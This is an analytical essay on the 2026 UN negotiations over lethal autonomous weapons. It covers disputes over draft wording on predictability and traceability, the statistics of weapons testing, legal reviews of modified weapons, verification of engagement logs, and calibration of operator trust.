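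Russia also proposed adding a passage from the group's 2019 report. Under this passage, states must consider the risk of civilian casualties during the design, testing and deployment of a weapon, and should consider other risks as appropriate, such as unintended engagements and loss of control. The addition would usefully extend the paragraph to people who work on the weapon long before an attack. But an army can consider a risk and then accept it, whereas the ban would require it not to use the weapon, so the addition could supplement the ban but not replace it.

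The United States said that the paragraph overlapped with the paragraphs around it and that it would want significant editorial changes. The Chair set the paragraph aside without a decision. Turkey recorded its understandings the next day and, according to the United Nations transcript, cited the rule on legal reviews as paragraph 37. That rule had been paragraph 38 a day earlier, so delegates must have deleted or merged one of the paragraphs before it. Turkey did not say which one, and it may have been the ban. Turkey also said that paragraph 32 contained the word "must", which would fit either the ban in Russia's wording or the next paragraph, on attacks against civilians, if that had moved up by one.

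### What counts as adequate

Delegates disagreed less about "adequately" than the repeated redrafting suggests. On 3 September, Turkey asked for a qualifier on "predictable" too, and suggested "adequately", "reasonably", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible". Pakistan, which had defended the four terms as the link between human control and accountability, replied that it was open to any qualifier and did not seek absolute predictability. No state could satisfy an unqualified clause read literally, and states that read it less literally would each supply their own qualifier.

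The harder question is what counts as "adequately reliable", which a speaker from Nottingham University told the group was unclear. Suppose, using invented figures, that a munition's seeker mistakes 2 in every 100 civilian radars for military ones. If ten civilian radars are within range and the errors are independent, the chance that it mistakes at least one for a target is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If none are within range, the chance is zero. A seeker that is adequate in one valley may therefore be inadequate in the next, so engineers cannot certify it as adequate without specifying where the army may use it.

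The United States made a proposal that would help with this, although it preferred to delete the clause. It complained that the draft's measures on understanding and bias were not clearly linked to their purpose of promoting compliance with the law of armed conflict. Pakistan and Ireland were willing to add such a link, and Switzerland was open to studying the language. With that link, a weapon would be predictable enough if its user could make the judgements that the law requires for the attack he is planning. This test sets no numerical threshold, but it specifies what predictability must be adequate for, and its results would differ between the two valleys.

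Switzerland added that the measures were recommendations and could go beyond existing law if they were useful for other purposes. This matters for traceability, which is more useful to investigators after an attack than to a commander before one. If the clause were meant only to support the commander's judgement, states could argue that records were unnecessary.

How much a qualifier matters also depends on the draft's verbs. The same afternoon, delegates discussed whether states should reduce bias "as feasible" or "as far as possible". Norway observed that the sentence already used "should", so it was only an encouragement. The United States and the United Kingdom agreed to do without either qualifier. The clause on predictability also came under a "should", so leaving it unqualified would not oblige anyone to achieve the impossible. The qualifier would become important if a treaty turned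 the recommendation into a duty, as campaigners want. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) recommended deleting the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to these measures, because the measures should themselves become obligations.

Canada suggested a different qualifier for a neighbouring paragraph, which would refer to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. This word describes the conduct of the person using the weapon, whereas "adequately" describes the weapon itself. Under Canada's wording, a court would ask what a careful commander could have foreseen with the information he had. He could pass this test with a fairly erratic weapon in an empty area, and fail it with an excellent weapon if he ignored a report of refugees on the road. Canada's wording is closer to the existing legal standard for attackers, but it gives engineers less guidance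 about what to build.

Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in the paragraph on human judgement for a similar reason. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". If a munition hit a school because of a fault that nobody could have discovered, its crew would break a rule requiring the weapon's actual effects to be lawful. Under a rule about anticipated effects, the crew would be judged on whether they had made a proper forecast.

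Sri Lanka objected to a looser qualifier, "as feasible", which the Chair had added to the revised paragraph 36's list of factors for people to consider when exercising judgement. Its delegate warned that the words turned a legal duty into a "discretionary operational preference" and could legitimise unmonitored attacks in intense fighting. Existing law already limits the duty to verify targets to what is feasible, so the words would change little there. But the rule of proportionality has no such exception. Even an officer who has no time to estimate the civilian harm may not launch an attack that he should expect to cause excessive harm, and "as feasible" could suggest otherwise.

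### Predictable operation and predictable effects

The ICRC described the July clause as covering the "operation and functioning" of autonomous weapons. In August, the Chair added their effects because he thought it inconsistent to require predictable operation and functioning but not predictable effects. The addition means that people also have to know what is in the area, because a weapon's effects depend partly on that.

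A state can do much to make a weapon's operation predictable before buying it. But predicting the weapon's effects in every place where the state's forces might later fight requires information that only exists at the time. A clause on effects therefore makes more sense as a condition that someone must check again before each attack than as a duty that a state fulfils once, before deployment.

Switzerland's delegate gave the main reason for requiring predictable effects when he asked how anyone could comply with the law, for instance when assessing collateral damage, without being able to predict a system's effects. Predictable operation alone would not be enough. A munition that always dives on the strongest signal in its band operates predictably, but a crew that has no list of local transmitters cannot estimate whom it will harm.

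The ICRC holds that users must control a weapon's effects but not necessarily the weapon itself. Along with Portugal, Ireland and Egypt, it asked for the draft to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the Chair's suggestions had omitted. Such a limit leaves users with less to predict, because a crew would know, for example, that its weapon can strike only twice.

States also disagreed about how long the user's judgement must remain effective. Singapore objected to a proposal that people retain the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and leave no time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

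The example is convincing for a single interception, but it does not show that the proposal is unworkable, because the crew of a ship's gun could still switch it off when an airliner approached. New Zealand and the ICRC worried that a determination made before the attack might satisfy the draft even if nobody acted on it.

A user's knowledge can also go out of date when the weapon itself changes. The December draft recommends that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including by learning during operation, without human intervention. It also recommends reviewing modifications that significantly affect how the weapon selects targets or what effects it is likely to have. Without such rules, a commander might understand the munition he trained with but launch one that behaves differently.

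### What "traceable" and "explainable" would add

Israel objected especially to "traceable". Its delegate said it was unclear what standard the clause's terms set or how they related to the law of armed conflict. Australia accepted that the terms mattered to many delegations, but saw a problem with using words that have separate technical meanings, according to the United Nations transcript.

The speaker from Nottingham University tried to solve this problem by defining all four terms. The speaker said they were familiar to technical and regulatory communities and already appeared in binding instruments. *Traceability* would mean recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. *Reliability* would be the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects. *Predictability* would mean reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour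 and performance, and *explainability* would mean understanding all of these and the inputs. The last two definitions apply only "under foreseeable conditions of use".

The proposed order also differs from the draft's in putting traceability first. This makes sense for engineers, who need trial records before they can estimate a seeker's reliability, and need that estimate before they can predict what the seeker will do.

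These definitions answer part of Russia's complaint that the terms are unclear. They set no threshold, since a probability of correct function could be 60% or 99.9%. The restriction to foreseeable conditions is reasonable for a legal duty, because people can't be blamed for failing to describe a situation nobody imagined. But it leaves out the situations that worry Roff and Danks most, in which a weapon meets something its trials did not cover.

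The definition of explainability is weaker than the usual one, because it requires people to understand the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour but doesn't require anyone to give reasons for a particular choice of target. A crew with a good functional understanding would already meet most of this requirement, and the introduction to the clause separately provided that people should be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. If explainability means no more than this, deleting the word on 3 September changed little.

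In the stronger sense, a munition is explainable if somebody can say why it chose one pulse over another. Some neural networks would fail this requirement however well they performed in trials. When the Chair deleted the word, the clause lost the part most likely to exclude opaque weapons with good records. Stop Killer Robots protested that explainability had always been one of the measures that give users a sufficient functional understanding. Chile also recorded its concern but was ready to accept the report.

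Losing the word matters mainly for investigations. If nobody can explain one wrong strike, investigators may not be able to tell whether the same fault affects the rest of the weapons in stock.

Records are useful only if someone is allowed to examine them. In its statement of 4 September, Turkey said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. A state could accept this and still give its own investigators full access. But investigators from other countries, including the one where the strike occurred, would have to rely on what the user's government chose to release.

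### Who has to understand the weapon

The December draft recommends ensuring that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood" and lists testing and training as methods, but the sentence does not specify who must understand them. On 3 September, the Chair replaced "are understood" with wording about what people *can* understand, because it is difficult to ensure that somebody has understood. He is right about the difficulty, but the change would allow a state to comply by issuing a good manual that no crew had read.

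Other parts of the December draft are more specific. They recommend guidance and training for the chain of command and for operators, interfaces that people can understand, and training on how the autonomous functions will work in the expected circumstances. None distinguishes what a commander must know from what an operator must know.

The operator and the commander often know different things. The operator may be the first to notice that the munition is circling the wrong valley, but may not know what the attack is meant to achieve. The commander can find out which radars are in the target valley, which aircraft will fly through it and how much the strike would help those aircraft. The commander is therefore best placed to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and Additional Protocol I places that duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack.

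Legal reviewers can study the trial data and ask the engineers why a seeker confuses two pulses, but they usually do so before anyone has chosen a place to attack. They need some technical understanding, because they must judge whether results from the test range are likely to hold elsewhere. Holland Michel describes an expectation that a system should act for intelligible reasons. It is more reasonable to expect reviewers to understand those reasons than to expect the same of an officer in the field.

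A functional understanding is enough for a commander if it covers what will trigger the weapon, which civilian objects resemble its targets, how often it confuses the two, what makes it fail and whether he can stop it. An operator needs less of this, but has to recognise when the weapon departs from the plan and know how to intervene. In a small drone team, one person may be both commander and operator and would need all of this knowledge.

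The United Kingdom argued against concentrating responsibility at one point in a weapon's life. It described human control as one of several kinds of control, some governing people and others equipment, and said that applying the law still requires human judgement. Israel similarly said that people can exercise judgement through system design, operational limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. Both describe how armed forces work, since commanders do not test their own munitions.

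The engineers may know a munition's blind spot and the intelligence staff may know what is in the valley, while the commander who decides on the attack knows neither. A rule that spreads judgement across a weapon's life should therefore require people to pass known limits on to whoever decides on the attack, in a form that person can use. The December draft's provisions on guidance and training come close to this, but they are only recommendations.

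Knowledge also matters when states buy weapons. UNODA's programme for the March session includes an event by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). According to SIPRI's description of the event, procurement is when officials specify how people will interact with a system and carry out legal reviews and assurance. A buyer who asks for an interface that shows only "target" or "no target" limits what the operator can know.

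In his final revisions, the Chair removed a paragraph under which states would have refrained from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected its "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Germany, Ireland, Brazil, New Zealand and several others regretted the removal. Without such a paragraph, the draft's ban would apply only to use. A manufacturer could sell a weapon that no crew could understand well enough to use lawfully, and the crew would have to discover this and refuse to launch it.

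Delegates also disagreed about whether states must adopt all the measures for human control or may choose among them. The ICRC said that all of them were necessary for any autonomous weapon, although the details could vary. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations, or as obligations that must all be met together, and wanted states to choose according to context. If states may choose, a state could rely on training its commanders and set no limit on the area or duration of a weapon's use. Control would then depend heavily on what the commanders know.

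### The mandate of November 2026

The group's draft report recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how to continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties agreed to a two-year process in which government experts will develop an instrument. The experts will also make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

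Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that a majority wanted a binding agreement, which the United States and Russia opposed. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop". The president of the conference said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of armed conflict and which they can only regulate.

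Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude such an instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

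The legal form of the rule is still undecided, and it will affect the dispute about what users must know. States that dislike "traceable" or "predictable" could accept the words in a political declaration without giving up much, and their opponents would gain little. In a protocol, whether an officer or a government had broken the law could depend on those words, so each side would have more reason to fight over "adequately" and over who must do the anticipating. Turkey has already put on record that the elements should not become a basis for a binding instrument.

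The parties will again need consensus, so any of the states that wanted to delete the clause can keep it out of a protocol. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly supported a resolution that called for states to negotiate an instrument, and the ICRC has urged states to find a way to act on it. The General Assembly can decide by vote, and a treaty that began there could contain stricter duties of knowledge than the United States or Russia would accept, though it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

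## Whether testing and legal review can supply the knowledge

Whatever the wording of a future instrument, somebody will have to determine whether a particular weapon is predictable or reliable enough to comply. Both sides in Geneva expect tests to provide much of the answer. The ICRC calls the draft's testing requirements essential for meaningful human control, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also relies heavily on tests. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the level of trust people can have in its performance. Indirect control is therefore limited by the quality of the evidence for that trust.

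### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose engineers fly a radar-hunting munition over a mixture of military and civilian transmitters and count an attack on a civilian one as a failure. The munition passes all 300 trials. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a munition that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would pass 300 in a row about 74% of the time. Testers therefore ask how high the failure rate could be before passing all 300 trials would be surprising.

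If the munition fails each trial with probability *p*, it passes each with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly treat a result as too surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest failure rate that they cannot rule out is then the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

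*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a weapon completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
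| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were at or above the bound, at most one test campaign in 20 would finish without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 470 trials in all, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests how low the relevant rates can be. Patriot air-defence batteries, which can engage incoming missiles automatically, shot down one British and one American aircraft by mistake. In a 2005 report on the Patriot, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is roughly 1 in 20,000, though this is a rough comparison because many of those aircraft never came near a battery. Testers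 would have needed some 60,000 clean trials to rule out a rate that high. Exercises had nevertheless given a warning, because according to the Board, the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed poorly in many of them, and nobody had properly fixed it.

The formula holds only if each trial has the same chance of failure, the trials do not influence one another, and they resemble how the army will use the weapon. It also does not hold if the scorers miss a failure or if anyone changes the weapon after the trials.

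Test runs can easily fail to be independent. If testers make 30 runs at each of ten sites, and some feature of each site determines the result of every run there, they have ten independent results rather than 300. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 26%.

Unrepresentative trials can mislead users even more. Suppose a hypothetical seeker fails in 0.1% of runs in dry weather and 20% of runs in heavy rain. If only three of the 300 trials take place in heavy rain, the seeker has a 38% chance of passing all 300. An officer who launches it into a storm may then think the risk of failure is at most 1%.

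Testers must also decide what counts as one trial, such as a single signal or a whole flight. If the bound on error is 1% for each civilian signal that the munition examines, the chance of at least one mistake on a flight past 50 such signals could be about 40%.

### How war departs from the test range

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that performed poorly in new conditions, according to the news site Defense One. The program had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When engineers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Its users could not have relied on its reported confidence to warn them that conditions had changed.

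Weather can have a similar effect. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps on Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images. Human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow.

Both results are old by the standards of AI, and neither system was a weapon. Newer programs may handle snow or an unfamiliar angle much better. But their makers would still have to think of a condition before they could test for it. The Air Force's engineers discovered the problem with the angle only because they had a second sensor to try.

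Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what can go wrong with the data a military system receives. The data may be incomplete, poor in quality or false, or may differ from the data for which engineers built and tested the system. For example, a hill may block half of a radar's pulses, or an enemy may broadcast fake ones. People can foresee that such failures will happen, but not when, where or with what result. Reading a warning in the manual therefore does little to help a commander predict what will happen in a particular operation.

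Test statistics are even less reliable as a guide to performance against an enemy, because he does not behave like a random sample. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how a team from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a system to detect Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. This is an anecdote about one prototype, but it illustrates a general difficulty. If one signal in 10,000 makes a munition attack the wrong transmitter, random trials will probably miss it. An enemy who finds that signal can broadcast it repeatedly, raising the failure rate in that area to nearly 100%.

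After a software update, the earlier trials are, strictly speaking, trials of a different weapon. A force that updated its seekers every month and wanted 300 clean trials of each version would have to run 3,600 a year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few participants in the January 2026 consultation pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications. A weapon that learns during use is even harder to test, because two munitions from the same batch may start to behave differently.

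Nobody can exhaustively test weapons that work together. Just ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, jamming or a second munition nearby, combine in 1,024 ways, and 300 trials without a failure for each combination would take 307,200 runs. Two munitions that each perform well alone may also cause each other to make errors. For example, one picks up a faint signal and reports a possible radar. The other, which has an equally faint reading, treats the report as confirmation and sends back a firmer one, which can lead to an attack that neither would have made alone.

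### What good testing can still establish

Testers know about these problems and can choose which conditions to test. If they flew 50 runs in heavy rain, they would almost certainly find the rain fault described earlier, since a seeker that fails 20% of the time has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of passing them all. Deliberately testing hard cases finds faults in far fewer trials than waiting for them to turn up. Testers can also pay people to act as the enemy and look for signals that fool the seeker. Such trials don't yield a single failure rate, but a commander can learn from them what to avoid, which is often more useful to him.

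Staged trials make it cheaper to find faults early. Engineers can play recorded signals to the seeker on a bench, fly it without a warhead over a range, use it in an exercise with jamming and decoys, and then allow a limited deployment. At each stage they learn which conditions to add to the next. The method works best for a weapon with few inputs and a narrow task, and less well for one used amid the street life of a town, where conditions vary far more. Testers can cover much of what a ship's gun will encounter when it fires at fast approaching objects, because those objects have a limited range of speeds and headings.

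Simulation can supply the large number of trials that live testing cannot. But 30,000 clean runs bound the failure rate only in the simulator, which may leave out whatever causes failures in the field. Testers therefore have to compare it with real flights. If they flew 100 randomly chosen simulated flights for real and the simulator had predicted every outcome, it could still, by the same rule as before, be wrong about up to 3% of flights. Simulations therefore cannot by themselves prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, however many the engineers run. They are more useful for finding faults and showing which live trials would be most informative.

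Run-time limits help with conditions that testers missed. Engineers can program a munition to abort when it leaves the assigned area, when its time runs out, or when jamming exceeds the level at which they tested it. In some unforeseen situations, these limits waste the mission but prevent a strike on the wrong target. They work best when they depend on simple measurements, such as position and time. A monitor that has to recognise an unfamiliar scene may fail in the same way as the seeker, and the Air Force program's misplaced confidence suggests that designers shouldn't rely on a program's own estimate of its reliability.

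Engineers don't have to repeat every trial after an update. They can play the recordings from earlier trials to the new version and check whether it makes new mistakes. This is quick and catches many of the update's accidental effects. It doesn't show how the new version responds to signals that aren't in the recordings, so engineers still need to run some new trials.

The reliability of tests also depends on who runs them. A programme office that wants its weapon in service has a motive to choose easy conditions. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' tests under realistic combat conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave this office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The services still test their weapons, but a smaller staff now checks whether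 those tests were hard enough. This weakens the American argument that testing makes new international rules unnecessary, because that argument depends on having testers who can judge a weapon unfit for service.

### The dispute over "realistic simulations"

The Geneva experts argued about some of the same issues when discussing how a future instrument should describe testing. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 recommended testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots warned that such simulations can indicate behaviour only for simpler, deterministic weapons, which always respond in the same way to the same input. The campaign said that nobody could reliably test more complex systems this way and that many of them could not be under meaningful human control anyway.

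The warning is sound about complexity but less sound about determinism. A neural network that has stopped learning can be deterministic and still hard to test, because it may receive billions of slightly different inputs. A weapon with a random element but only a few possible inputs may be easier to test. The number of situations that the weapon treats differently is a better guide than determinism to whether simulation can cover them.

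By July, the draft referred to "realistic and variable" operational environments, and the ICRC asked states to keep this wording. The Chair's August suggestions dropped both adjectives. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, Australia wanted "realistic" back because realistic simulations give people confidence in the system and inform their judgement. Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Mexico said tests must reflect how unpredictable combat is, and accepted an ICRC suggestion to refer to representativeness. Singapore and Panama also supported the ICRC's wording.

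Others wanted a shorter or weaker sentence. The United Kingdom proposed "including, when necessary, within simulations", arguing that armies can sometimes establish a weapon's performance by other means. Spain wanted the sentence to end after "conducting testing and evaluation". The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia called the revised wording heavy and hard to understand, and proposed a simpler phrase about realistic simulations in the expected operational environments.

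Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, made the most useful contribution. Its speaker worried that without the word "variable", the text would allow tests in a few environments that do not reflect actual use, and suggested testing performance in "representative and anticipated" environments and mentioning simulation as one method. The statistics depend on whether the whole set of simulations is representative. A set of 300 runs in dry weather may not be, even if each run is realistic in every detail.

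Even the better wording, "anticipated" environments, covers only those the testers have thought of, and an enemy will try to create others. The draft could also require tests against deliberate deception. The British point is reasonable for simple weapons, since a state that has fired a gun at thousands of target drones may not need a simulator. But for a weapon with many possible inputs, a state that skipped simulation would probably test far too little.

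Some participants in the January consultation objected that testing, training and legal reviews should be obligations rather than recommendations. A duty to test would be an improvement, but a state could meet it with 30 easy trials unless the instrument also required testers to record the test conditions and justify the number of trials.

### How reviewers use test results

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer, usually a military lawyer, needs more than a single failure rate from the engineers. If the seeker in the earlier example fails in rain, the lawyer could approve it for dry weather only, or refuse approval until the engineers fix the fault. Mexico said in September that legal reviews identify in advance the conditions under which a weapon's use would be lawful.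 But a condition in a review has no effect until somebody puts it into the orders and manuals that reach the commander.

A reviewer has more to assess with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle. A soldier chooses the rifle's target, so the reviewer can mostly leave it to the soldier to judge whom it will hit. With a munition that selects radars, the reviewer has to judge whether the seeker identifies them accurately enough, and the law sets no numerical standard for this. The reviewer also cannot determine whether a future attack will be proportionate, because he does not know the target's military value or who will be nearby. A commander can learn from the review what the weapon does under stated conditions, but must find out whether those conditions hold.

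A lawyer also depends on engineers to explain what the tests left out. If the file records that the munition passed 300 trials but not that all took place at one desert site, the lawyer may approve it for conditions in which nobody has tested it. Reviewers could guard against this by asking for the list of test conditions before looking at the results, and by having the engineers state which conditions they consider untested.

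More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but researchers have usually counted only about 20 states or fewer known to have a standing review procedure. Others may review weapons without saying so. Ukraine told the September session that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures and some parties have none. It regarded reviews as an emerging standard of international law and thought them especially important for technologies whose capabilities people do not fully understand.

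The draft's paragraph on reviews caused a dispute because it used the language of Article 36 and began with "must". Turkey, which is not a party, asked states to delete the phrase about studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon, and to restore the words "as appropriate". The United States wanted to delete "must", and India wanted to insert "existing" before "obligations". Panama replied that the paragraph already referred to states' obligations under applicable law and so did not bind any state to a treaty it had not joined. The Chair had changed the wording with those differences in mind (United Nations transcript of that morning's session). In its statement of 4 September, Turkey recorded its understanding that each state conducts reviews under its own obligations (United Nations transcript). The group adopted its report by consensus that day, as the Chair later told the body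 preparing the Review Conference (separate United Nations transcript).

### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Reviewers approve a particular version of a weapon, which is a problem if engineers later retrain the seeker. The December draft called for further reviews only for modifications with a "significant impact". Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because governments could read it too permissively. In September, Mexico and Belgium objected to "substantial", and the United Kingdom said "material" was more familiar to people who conduct legal reviews. The Chair adopted "material" throughout the text because he found words such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous.

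None of these adjectives helps much with machine learning, because engineers often learn whether a modification matters only by testing it. Retraining a network on 200 new recordings may look like a minor update but change how the network responds to a civilian radar it used to ignore. It makes sense to run a quick set of standard tests after every change and repeat the legal review if the results differ in a way that could affect the weapon's lawful use. A full legal review of every update would be slow, and reviewers would soon stop reading the files closely.

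The United States said on 3 September that it could not accept the subparagraph on modifications at all. Brazil reminded the meeting that the American delegation had earlier suggested alternative wording, which on Brazil's account would refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which the weapons can lawfully be used. This is a better test than the size of the modification. A longer-lasting battery may be a small engineering change, but it lets a munition search into the evening rush hour, while a complete rewrite of the navigation code may change nothing of legal importance. The American wording works only if the first review specified the lawful circumstances, so it would also encourage better first reviews.

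The United Kingdom found another fault in the subparagraph, which was worded to check whether the *modification* complied with the law. A reviewer needs to know whether the modified weapon can still comply. Ukraine opposed merging the subparagraph with the one on new weapons because the two cover different cases, and called the subparagraph on modifications an important safeguard against misuse of technologies. Utrecht University suggested that reviews should ensure "continued" compliance, to stress that the duty lasts throughout a weapon's life.

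Reviewers can do less about a weapon that learns during an operation, because they cannot examine a version that does not yet exist. They could require engineers to freeze the parts that select targets before each launch, and approve new versions between operations after the standard tests. They could also approve a range within which certain settings may change, such as a filter that adjusts to background noise, if the engineers have tested the whole range. If the weapon can change in other ways, a reviewer who approves it is also approving versions that no one has examined. The December draft's limit on weapons that change their own mission parameters would help, but it too depends on what a government considers significant.

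### Whether states can check one another

Governments understandably keep most reviews and test results secret. An enemy who learned that a seeker fails in heavy rain would know when to move his radars. But other states then have to take a government's word that its weapons are lawful and well tested. They may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that a rival has lowered its standards, and lower their own to keep up.

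The December draft encourages states to exchange relevant practice on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. The United Kingdom thought this the most valuable part of the paragraph because it could build international confidence in the standards states apply. Exchange can help a ministry without a review procedure set one up. It is less likely to reassure a rival, because a government can describe an excellent procedure without showing that it followed it for a particular munition. States with weaker procedures also have less reason to describe them.

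States could make such exchanges more informative without revealing how well their own weapons perform. UNODA's programme for the 2026 sessions lists a UNIDIR field manual with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and guiding questions on the law. At the second session, UNIDIR ran four workshops based on such scenarios. If several governments published how their reviewers would assess the same imaginary weapon, others could see which error rates and test conditions each would accept. They would still not know whether the reviewers are equally strict when their own armed forces want the weapon.

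The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has similar strengths and weaknesses. More than 50 states endorsed it, though not Russia or China. It calls for legal reviews and for rigorous testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. If a system keeps learning or updating itself, states should check that its critical safety features have not deteriorated. These commitments are sensible and cover updates more directly than the Geneva drafts do. But the declaration is not legally binding, provides for no inspections, and leaves the auditing of a system's data and documentation to the state's own defence personnel. Endorsing states also undertake to release information about how they implement the declaration, but each decides for itself what is appropriate to release.

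Logs would provide evidence about actual attacks. On 2 September, Utrecht University proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them recount and review how a weapon functioned. This was partly to preserve traceability if states could not agree on the clause containing that word. The United Kingdom took traceability to include the data behind a system and the logic of its decisions, and preferred to refer only to explainability. The Utrecht proposal is narrower and easier to apply. Logs would also improve later tests, since engineers could replay the signals a munition encountered in the field and add the difficult ones to their trials. However, the proposal leaves the logs with the state that carried out the attack.

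An older idea would let outsiders check that nobody had altered the logs. In a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of each engagement and deposit a cryptographic code, calculated from the record, with an international body. The code reveals nothing about the record's contents, but changing even one character of the record produces a different code. If someone later disputed a strike, the state would hand over the record and inspectors would recalculate the code. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the deposit.

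Gubrud and Altmann wanted to use these records to verify that a person had controlled each attack, but the same technique would work for records of an autonomous weapon's signals and software version. The technique cannot show that a record was true when the state sealed it. Somebody would also need the authority to demand the record, because governments with something to hide would otherwise refuse.

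Outside observers could also attend trials. They would not need the source code, since they could bring their own transmitters and record which ones the munition attacked. Allies who plan to fight together might agree to this. Rivals are much less likely to, because observers would learn from each trial how to deceive the weapon, and the host could install different software the next day. Verifying what a munition's software will do is harder than counting missiles in a silo, and even if inspectors found no autonomous mode, a later update could add one.

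Turkey refuses to read the experts' report as requiring anyone to share source code or training data, which suggests that some governments would grant little access under any future accord. Governments are more likely to accept a duty to keep logs, partly because they could do so without showing the logs to anyone else.

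## Whether operators' trust follows what they know

Test results and logs help civilians only if they change how people use the weapon. The rules on training and explanation under discussion in Geneva rest on the assumption that people who know a system better will judge better when to trust it. Psychologists and political scientists have examined this assumption in experiments, mostly with civilians at a screen. The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq were a harder test, in which trained crews trusted their system and killed three airmen on their own side.

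### Trust that is too high or too low

John Lee and Katrina See examined calibrated trust in a 2004 review of research on automation. People over-trust a system if they rely on it beyond its abilities, and under-trust it if they ignore or override it when it is right. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how finely people's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. A crew with good resolution would trust a radar-hunting munition slightly less in drizzle and much less in a storm.

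Over-trust often appears as automation bias, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides into two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an operator fires at an airliner because the screen labels it a missile. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when following it would be better. Cools and Maathuis also use "automation bias" for under-trust, but separate terms are clearer because training that corrects one tendency may worsen the other.

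Trusting a system too little can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, examines the case alongside the Patriot incidents and the destruction of two other airliners, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

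### Why the setting changes what a correct call is worth

Suppose a classifier finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. An operator who knows both figures might conclude that the machine is right 95% of the time when it reports a target. Whether that is true depends on how many of the objects in view are targets. If *b* is the share that are targets, the share of "target" calls that are right is

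0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)).

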